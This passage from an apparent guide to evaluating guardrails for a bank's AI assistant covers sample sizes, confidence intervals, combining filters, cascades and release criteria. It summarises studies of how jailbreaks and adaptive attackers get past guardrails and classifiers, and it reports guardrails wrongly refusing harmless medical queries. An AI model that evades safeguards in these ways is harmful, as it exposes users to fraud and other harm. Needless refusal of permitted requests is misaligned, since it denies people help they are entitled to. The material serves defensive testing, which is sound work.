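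The bank should keep its test messages private and not send them to a vendor that might train on them. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a US programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, starting with image analysis. Using the test messages to choose a threshold can also make the test less reliable, because the threshold will suit those messages unusually well. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds on a separate set, whose ordinary prompts were unrelated to coding, and then tested on coding prompts.

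### How many cases are enough

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance for technical staff who evaluate language models, including those at companies that only deploy them. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the draft. It recommends power analysis, which means working out how many cases a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. The guide does not cover adversarial tests of safeguards, but the same calculation applies to guardrails.

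Suppose the bank wants to show that its guardrail wrongly flags fewer than 0.05% of allowed requests, the limit in the earlier example of a false-positive budget. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent requests is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn), so pn is about −ln 0.05, which is 3.0. Zero errors in n cases therefore puts the rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To get 3/n down to 0.05%, the bank needs 6,000 allowed requests without a single error. (The 95% intervals given earlier for small samples are two-sided, which makes the limit 3.7/n.)

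Each error raises the number of requests required:

| Wrong flags found | Upper limit on the rate | Requests needed to show a rate under 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | About 6,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | About 9,500 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | About 12,600 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | About 15,500 |

A guardrail with a true error rate of 0.02%, well within the limit, has only a 30% chance of passing a test of 6,000 requests with no errors allowed. With 15,500 requests and up to three errors allowed, its chance rises to 62%. The bank has to fix the size of the test in advance, because adding requests until the result looks good gives a bad guardrail several chances to pass.

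The bank doesn't need 15,500 labels for this test. It can run the guardrail on random messages from its logs and have people read only the flagged ones, since a message that passes can't be a false positive. The few violations in the sample hardly change the total number of harmless messages if they are counted as harmless.

Recall takes more work to measure. If one message in a thousand breaks the policy, finding 200 violations by random sampling means reading about 200,000 messages. The bank will have to write most of its test violations or take them from past incidents. Taking them from messages the same guardrail has flagged would inflate its measured recall, because the violations it missed would never enter the test.

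Suppose the guardrail catches 190 of 200 violations. The usual 95% interval for a share p of n cases is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 92% to 98%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this formula is unreliable for small tests. In the paper's simulations with 100 cases, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If the guardrail makes no errors on the test, the interval has zero width, as if the guardrail were certain to be perfect.

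They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 190 out of 200, it runs from 91.0% to 97.3%. That may sound precise, but it means the guardrail could miss anywhere from 27 to 90 of every 1,000 violations.

Splitting the test into groups widens the intervals. If 50 of the violations are in Malay and the guardrail catches 47 of them, the interval for its recall in Malay runs from 84% to 98%. Published results have this problem too. The rates for harmless security conversations in the Gemini study are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test had only 61 of them. The probe the team chose flagged 11.5% of these by mistake, or seven conversations, and the Wilson interval runs from 6% to 22%. A bank should therefore set a minimum number of cases for each group it cares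 about, as well as for the whole test.

### Comparing two guardrails on the same cases

Suppose a new guardrail catches 190 of the 200 violations and the old one catches 180. Their separate intervals overlap, at 91% to 97% and 85% to 93%, but that doesn't settle whether the new one is better. Both guardrails saw the same messages, so the cases on which they had the same result say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the others. If the new guardrail alone catches b violations and the old one alone catches c, the statistic is

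(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The same totals can lead to different conclusions:

| | Only the new one catches | Only the old one catches | Statistic | Gain in recall, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old one misses everything the new one misses, and 10 more | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 to 8 points |
| They never miss the same violation | 20 | 10 | 3.3 | −0.3 to 10.3 points |

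With so few disagreements, an exact calculation is safer than the formula. If the guardrails were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 0 would happen 0.2% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would happen about 10% of the time. The top row is therefore good evidence that the new guardrail is better, while the bottom row is only weak evidence. The bank can't tell from two recall figures which row applies, so it should ask vendors for results on each case.

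The bottom row shows that the two guardrails never miss the same violation, so running both would catch all 200, though it would also add their wrong blocks together.

### Why related prompts count for less

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. If the bank writes 600 harmless messages and has a language model paraphrase each one nine times, it has 6,000 messages but far fewer than 6,000 independent tests. A guardrail that handles one version of a question about lost cards will probably handle the other nine.

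A common correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of versions of each message and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 6,000 messages count as about 1,090 independent ones. Zero errors then puts the false-positive rate below roughly 0.27%, not 0.05%. If all ten versions always give the same result, the 6,000 messages count as only 600.

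The same applies to violations. Kramár and colleagues made their test of known jailbreaks by applying each jailbreak to every harmful prompt in another test, so many cases share a prompt or a jailbreak. Bowyer and colleagues found that even intervals adjusted for such groups are too narrow when the test is small, and they recommend a Bayesian model instead. Writing more varied messages is simpler, if the bank can afford it.

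NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Running each message more times can make benchmark accuracy very precise, but generalized accuracy remains uncertain because the test contains only some of the possible questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The bank needs generalized accuracy, since its customers won't send the messages in its test set.

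NIST suggests a statistical model that estimates how difficult each question is and separates variation between questions from inconsistency in answers to the same question. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks. When reading small tables, the models were more consistent on each question, but their results varied more between questions. The pattern was reversed for logical fallacies. Repeated runs are more useful for tasks like logical fallacies, or for an assistant that words its answers differently each time. They add no information for a guardrail that always gives the same message the same score, so the bank's money is better spent on new messages.

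## Testing guardrail and model together before release

How often the bank's assistant will turn away honest customers or help a fraudster depends on the guardrail's errors, the model's errors, and whether both make errors on the same messages. The bank therefore can't predict these outcomes from the guardrail's error rates alone, even if those rates are precise. A system-level test runs the guardrail and the model together and scores what reaches the user.

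Wang and colleagues put several guardrails around Llama-3-8B and tried nine kinds of attack. On average, Prompt Guard let 60% of attacks through and a version of SelfDefend let 43% through. But attacks on the whole system succeeded 16.3% of the time with Prompt Guard and 16.0% with SelfDefend, because the model refused most of the extra attacks that Prompt Guard missed. Without any guardrail, 23.7% succeeded. SmoothLLM, which alters the wording of prompts, blocked half of the attacks but still raised the success rate to 30.3%, possibly because the model was less likely to refuse the altered prompts.

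### Two filters on the same message

Suppose the bank adds a second guardrail to guardrail A, which catches 95% of forbidden messages and wrongly flags 1% of allowed ones. The new one catches 90% and wrongly flags 2%.

If either guardrail can block, an allowed message gets through only when both pass it. With false-positive rates f1 and f2 and independent errors, the chance of that is (1 − f1)(1 − f2), so

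combined false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − f1)(1 − f2) = 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 2.98%

If both must agree before the system blocks, the rate is

f1 × f2 = 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02%

The same two formulas give a recall of 99.5% when either can block and 85.5% when both must agree. Doctors call the first rule "believe the positive" and the second "believe the negative" (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*).

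Guardrails rarely make independent errors, because a question about skimmers that confuses one will often confuse another. If ρ is the correlation between their flags on allowed messages, the share of allowed messages that both flag is

f1 × f2 + ρ × √(f1(1 − f1) × f2(1 − f2))

The added term raises the false-positive rate when both must agree and lowers it by the same amount when either can block. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* uses equivalent formulas to combine tests for a disease of sheep. With a correlation of 0.5 among both forbidden and allowed messages, the two guardrails perform like this:

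| Rule | Recall, independent errors | Recall, correlation 0.5 | False-positive rate, independent errors | False-positive rate, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either can block | 99.5% | 96.2% | 2.98% | 2.28% |
| Both must agree | 85.5% | 88.8% | 0.02% | 0.72% |

Correlation worsens the bottom right figure most, making it 36 times as high. At a base rate of 0.1%, the precision of the "both must agree" rule falls from 81% to 11%, barely better than the 8.7% of guardrail A alone. When either guardrail can block, correlation lowers recall. The new guardrail catches 90% of all forbidden messages but only 25% of those that A misses, which are the ones the bank bought it to catch.

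The bank can measure the correlation only by running both guardrails on the same labelled messages and counting how often both misclassify the same message, with separate counts for forbidden and allowed messages.

Adding a weak filter can block many more harmless prompts while catching few additional attacks, even when the filters' errors are independent. In Red Hat's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026), a pattern-matching filter caught 17% of prompts that try to manipulate a model and wrongly blocked 3.3% of harmless ones, while a small trained classifier caught 82% and wrongly blocked 2.3%. If either filter could block a prompt and their errors were independent, together they would catch about 85% of manipulation attempts but wrongly block 5.5% of harmless prompts, more than double the classifier's rate alone. Red Hat suggests keeping patterns for narrow, specific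 conditions, where they should cause fewer false alarms.

### When the parts change each other

The formulas assume that each filter only makes a yes-or-no decision. Some safeguards also change the model's input, and for those the formulas don't predict the result even with the correct correlation.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, combined seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected model. They tested 100 harmless prompts on each safeguard separately and then on all seven together:

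| How they got the figure | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Model with no safeguards | 8% |
| Prompts that at least one safeguard refused when tested alone | 60% |
| Prediction if the seven refused independently | 81% |
| All seven together | 83% |

The prediction that assumes independence is close only by coincidence. The safeguards' refusals overlapped heavily, so the second figure is 60% rather than 81%. But the combined system also refused 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused on its own. Two of the seven safeguards change how the model generates its answer, one of them by adding an instruction that encourages refusals. Together, they can make the model refuse a prompt that it would have answered under either change alone.

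The separate tests also underestimated how many attacks would get through. Based on those tests, 47.3% of attacks should have gotten past all of a set of six safeguards, but 57.3% did. The best of the six let through 64.7% on its own, so adding the other five reduced that by 7.4 points. None of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled did better than its stronger member alone. A bank would deploy a much less aggressive stack around a much stronger model, so the sizes of these effects won't carry over, but the bank can expect similar surprises if one of its guardrails edits prompts.

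### A good refusal replaced by a bad one

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, tested guardrails on 1,100 high-risk medical queries, such as requests for lethal doses. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma each blocked over 98% of them. On 1,000 harmless medical exam questions, the paper's appendix gives false-positive rates of 6.4% for Llama Guard and 1.3% for ShieldGemma. (The main text gives 7.4% and 5.3%, and its count of ShieldGemma's blocks works out at 95%, so the comparison between the two is shaky.)

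Either guardrail looks like a clear improvement by these scores. Li and colleagues then used an LLM judge to score the replies users received. The "safe helpfulness" score is high when a reply avoids harmful details and still gives useful guidance, such as where to get medical help.

| | Llama-3.1-8B: unsafe replies | Llama-3.1-8B: safe helpfulness | OpenBioLLM-8B: unsafe replies | OpenBioLLM-8B: safe helpfulness |
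|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 1.6% | 96.2 | 61.8% | 37.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.1% | 1.3 | 0.1% | 1.3 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 1.6% | 50.8 | 34.0% | 19.7 |

Llama-3.1-8B already handled nearly all of these queries well. Llama Guard prevented about 16 unsafe replies but replaced more than 1,000 good ones with a canned refusal. For OpenBioLLM, a medical model, the same guardrail prevented nearly 680 unsafe replies, which easily justifies the lost helpfulness. The guardrail's recall is the same in both cases, so a team can't tell from recall which situation it is in.

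OpenAI's moderation tool blocked 46% of the queries, but Llama's rate of unsafe replies didn't change. The tool seems to have blocked almost only queries that the model would have handled safely. If the tool's errors had been independent of the model's, the rate would have fallen to about 0.9%.

The drop to 1.3 happened partly because the researchers' block message offered no guidance and so earned no points. A bank could easily write more helpful messages. For example, its guardrail could give a crisis line to a customer who seems to be in distress, and the fraud team's number to one who asks about card fraud. The bank should then score the block messages in the same test as the model's replies, since customers read both.

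### Cascades: escalate first, refuse later

A cascade achieves the low false-positive rate of two filters without running both on every message. The first stage uses little compute and checks every message. It sends the messages it flags to a more accurate stage that uses more compute, instead of refusing them. The first stage can therefore raise many false alarms without annoying users. But a harmful message that it misses never reaches the second stage, so the first stage needs a low threshold for flagging.

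If the first stage costs c1 per message, the second costs c2, and the first escalates a share e of traffic, the average cost is

c1 + e × c2

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes such a two-stage system, built at Anthropic as the successor to the weapons classifiers of Sharma and colleagues. In an early version, the first stage used a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic, so average compute was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the second stage's. The final version uses a probe as its first stage, which adds almost no compute because the model has already computed the activations the probe reads. It escalates 5.5% of traffic, which reduces average compute to about 0.055 times the second stage's, an eighth of the early version's. The second stage evaluates the answer together with the question, and the system bases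 its decision on a weighted average of the two stages' scores.

The paper reports three headline numbers, and each is narrower than it sounds.

The refusal rate of 0.05% is the share of all requests the system flagged during a month of production traffic. It includes correct flags, so the system wrongly flagged at most about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The month was a silent trial, so no user was refused, and the figure doesn't show how often the system would block chemists. Anthropic calls the rate an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. In the paper's own comparison, the final system flags about a third less than the previous generation (0.073%) and somewhat more than the early two-stage version (0.036%).

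The 40-fold compute saving is relative to a single large classifier that reads every exchange, which used 50% more compute than the previous generation. Relative to that generation, the saving is about 29-fold. Part of the saving comes from a newer, more efficient model in the second stage, which alone cut compute threefold. These figures cover only the classifiers. Anthropic says the classifiers used to add 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and now add about 1%, so total compute falls by roughly 18%.

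People spent the 1,700 hours attacking the system for a bounty, in about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions. This is good evidence that breaking the system takes effort. It is weaker evidence that the system is more robust than its predecessor, which had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. If the two were equally robust, a result at least this favourable would still occur about 15% of the time. No one in the bounty programme found an attack that worked fully on all eight questions. The same was true of the early two-stage version, but experts outside the programme then found attacks that worked across the domain. No one used these hours to test requests for help with card fraud.

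The bank could build a cascade from guardrail A and a larger second model. In a million messages, A escalates 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 allowed ones. Suppose the bank tests the second model on messages that A has flagged, so that the results account for the correlation between the two, and finds that it catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 4% of the allowed ones. The cascade then catches about 902 harmful messages and wrongly blocks about 400, or 0.04%, of the allowed ones. At the earlier costs of $500 per miss and $5 per wrong block, its errors cost about $51,000 per million messages, compared with $75,000 for setting A and $102,500 for setting B.

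### Delay and cost per request

Wang and colleagues judge guardrails on security, efficiency and utility. Security is how rarely attacks succeed, and utility is how rarely the guardrail blocks harmless requests. For efficiency they use two differences:

extra delay = average response time with the guardrail − average response time without it

extra memory = peak GPU memory with the guardrail − peak GPU memory without it

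Memory matters to a bank that runs its own hardware. A bank that rents a guardrail by the request can use the price instead.

When a guardrail blocks a message before the model starts writing, the average delay falls, so wrong blocks make the guardrail look faster. The bank should measure delay only on messages that got an answer.

NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* gives an example with a company chatbot and 215 test conversations:

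| Guardrails | Average delay | 95th percentile | Policy violations detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only instructions to the model | 0.91 s | 0.97 s | 75% |
| Content checks on input and output | 1.29 s | 1.38 s | 83% |
| Same, plus jailbreak detection | 1.36 s | 1.45 s | 89% |
| Same, plus topic control | 1.44 s | 1.66 s | 99% |

A 24-point improvement may be well worth an extra half second in a chatbot, but the table doesn't include a false-positive rate, so readers can't tell how many harmless questions the extra checks blocked.

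The 95th percentile is the delay that only one reply in twenty exceeds, and customers remember those slow replies. In Red Hat's test, the trained classifier took 45 milliseconds on a typical prompt but 294 at the 95th percentile. Even that percentile would not capture delays in the second stage of the bank's cascade, because only 1.1% of messages reach it, so the bank has to time escalated messages separately. It also needs many of them, because OpenAI's evaluation tool runs 50 timing tests by default, which leaves only two or three beyond the 95th percentile.

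Computing costs are often small next to the cost of errors. If the first stage costs $0.20 per thousand messages and the second costs $4, the cascade costs about $0.24 per thousand to run. Phone calls about wrongly blocked messages cost the bank about $50 per thousand messages under setting A and $2 under the cascade. Skipping the second stage would therefore save about four cents per thousand messages and add about $48 in phone calls.

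Wang and colleagues also average five normalised measures into one score. Prompt Guard ranks first because it is fast and uses little memory, even though it lets 60% of attacks through. The input-checking version of GuardReasoner, another guardrail, ranks last, although attacks succeed least often against it. Giving memory and security equal weight may suit a hobbyist with one graphics card, but not a bank, where security matters more.

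### People who try again

Recall on a fixed test set measures only how many of those particular messages the guardrail catches. A fraudster whose message gets blocked can change it and try again, and needs only one version to pass. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, there would be about a 51% chance that at least one of 14 attempts passed.

Real attempts aren't independent. The guardrail may catch some requests however the attacker words them, or he may learn from each block and need far fewer than 14 tries. Once an attack works, other people can copy it. Recall in live use can then fall within days while the test set score stays the same.

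In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the guard classifier let through 3% of attacks from one automated attacker that adapted to it, and 19% from a second that worked differently and had a thirtieth of the budget. The study also tested a probe, the type of safeguard Anthropic uses as the first stage of its cascade. The probe separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well, with an ROC area of 0.93, but blocked only 30 of 800 prompts from attackers that adapted. Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than other classifiers, and its own probe did well on past attacks that people had written. The two probe results don't contradict each other, because Anthropic's came from a fixed set of attacks. The hours of live attacks on the complete system are better evidence for Anthropic's design than its probe's score on that set.

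Averages can hide this too. In Wang and colleagues' tests with GuardReasoner checking inputs, attacks succeeded 13.5% of the time on average, but 92% when the attacker adapted during a conversation.

The bank should therefore pay skilled people to attack the complete assistant, and report how many attackers there were, how long they tried, what counted as success and how soon the first success came. If no attack succeeds, that means little unless the report gives the hours spent. Because customers log in, the bank can also count flags per account and have someone look at an account that collects several in an hour. Tests of single messages don't measure this defence.

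### From written policy to full release

A sensible order puts the cheap tests first, so that a failure costs little:

1. Write the policy, with examples on both sides of each rule. If two reviewers can't agree on what it forbids, no later score will mean much.
2. Label a test set under that policy and keep part of it aside for the final decision.
3. Score each guardrail and model offline. This eliminates weak candidates and shows which component to fix.
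4. Test the complete system, including its block messages, tools and hand-offs, and have people attack it.
5. Run the guardrail silently on live traffic.
6. Release to a small share of customers, then to more.

During silent running, the guardrail logs flags without blocking anything, so the bank can measure the real flag rate and delays and collect a sample of flags to label. The bank can also see how the model responds to each flagged message, which it can't see at any later stage because the guardrail will block the answer. If the model already politely refuses nearly all the flagged fraud requests, the guardrail adds less than the bank would expect from its recall.

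Silent running can't show how customers react to a block. The new guardrail doesn't block fraudsters during the test, so they don't adapt to it, and its measured recall will probably be higher than its recall after release. Harmful messages also get answers during silent running, so a bank should keep its existing guardrail on and run only the new one silently. A bank without an existing guardrail can first replay messages from its old chat service. Silent running doesn't change anyone's answer, unlike Fable 5's hidden safeguard.

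The first stage of a release mostly finds operational faults, such as failed hand-offs or slow replies. With 100,000 messages a day, 1% of customers send about 1,000, of which one is harmful. That is far too few harmful messages to check recall, and at a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the bank would see only one wrong block every two days. At 10% of customers, there are about five wrong blocks a day, so a month gives a usable estimate of the false-positive rate. The bank should assign customers to the new version at random and decide beforehand which results would make it switch back.

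### A release table for the bank assistant

Suppose the bank has put its fine-tuned model behind three candidate guardrails. It set the limits before it saw these invented results:

| Metric | Limit | Setting A | Setting B | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud requests that get usable help, upper end of 95% interval | 5% | 3.5% | **8.2%** | 4.7% |
| Cases with invented content where money moves | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
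| Allowed messages wrongly blocked | 0.05% | **1%** | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| Support cases handled correctly | At least 78% | 83% | 84% | 84% |
| Block messages that say where to get help | At least 95% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Extra delay, 95th percentile | 0.5 s | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Extra delay for escalated messages | 2 s | None escalated | None escalated | 1.2 s |
| Guardrail cost per 1,000 messages | $1 | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.24 |

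Figures in bold fall outside their limits. The top row is based on 600 fraud requests sent to the complete system, and it uses the upper end of the interval because 600 requests are too few to estimate the rate precisely. With setting A, the system gave usable help on 12 of them (2%), whereas multiplying the guardrail's 5% miss rate by the 16% of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse would have predicted 0.8%. The limit on wrong blocks comes from a staffing budget of 50 calls a day, so the average is good enough for that row. The 78% minimum for support cases is what the base model achieves with a good prompt, because a fine-tuned system that does worse isn't worth releasing.

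The cascade meets every limit, so the bank can release it. If two candidates had passed, the bank would choose the one with the lower expected cost under the cost rule.

The choice is harder if the bank has only settings A and B, because each breaks a limit that the other meets. The bank needs a rule for this before the results arrive, or whoever argues hardest for the launch will choose which limit to relax. A reasonable rule for this assistant is never to relax the limits in the first two rows, which concern stolen or misdirected money, to meet a limit below them. That rules out setting B, even though it is more pleasant for honest customers.

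That leaves setting A, which causes 20 times as many wrong blocks as the call centre can handle. The bank shouldn't quietly raise that limit either. It can release setting A to 5% of customers, who send about 5,000 messages a day and would cause about 50 wrong blocks, which is as many as the staff can handle. It can then expand the release as it hires people or improves the guardrail. Anthropic made a related choice with Fable 5's biology safeguards, but it limited the subjects the model would handle instead of the number of users.

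If no setting met the first two limits, a smaller release wouldn't help, because a fraudster might be among the 5%. The bank would have to remove whatever causes the harm, for example by letting the assistant explain transfers but not prepare them. It would then have to run the system-level test again.
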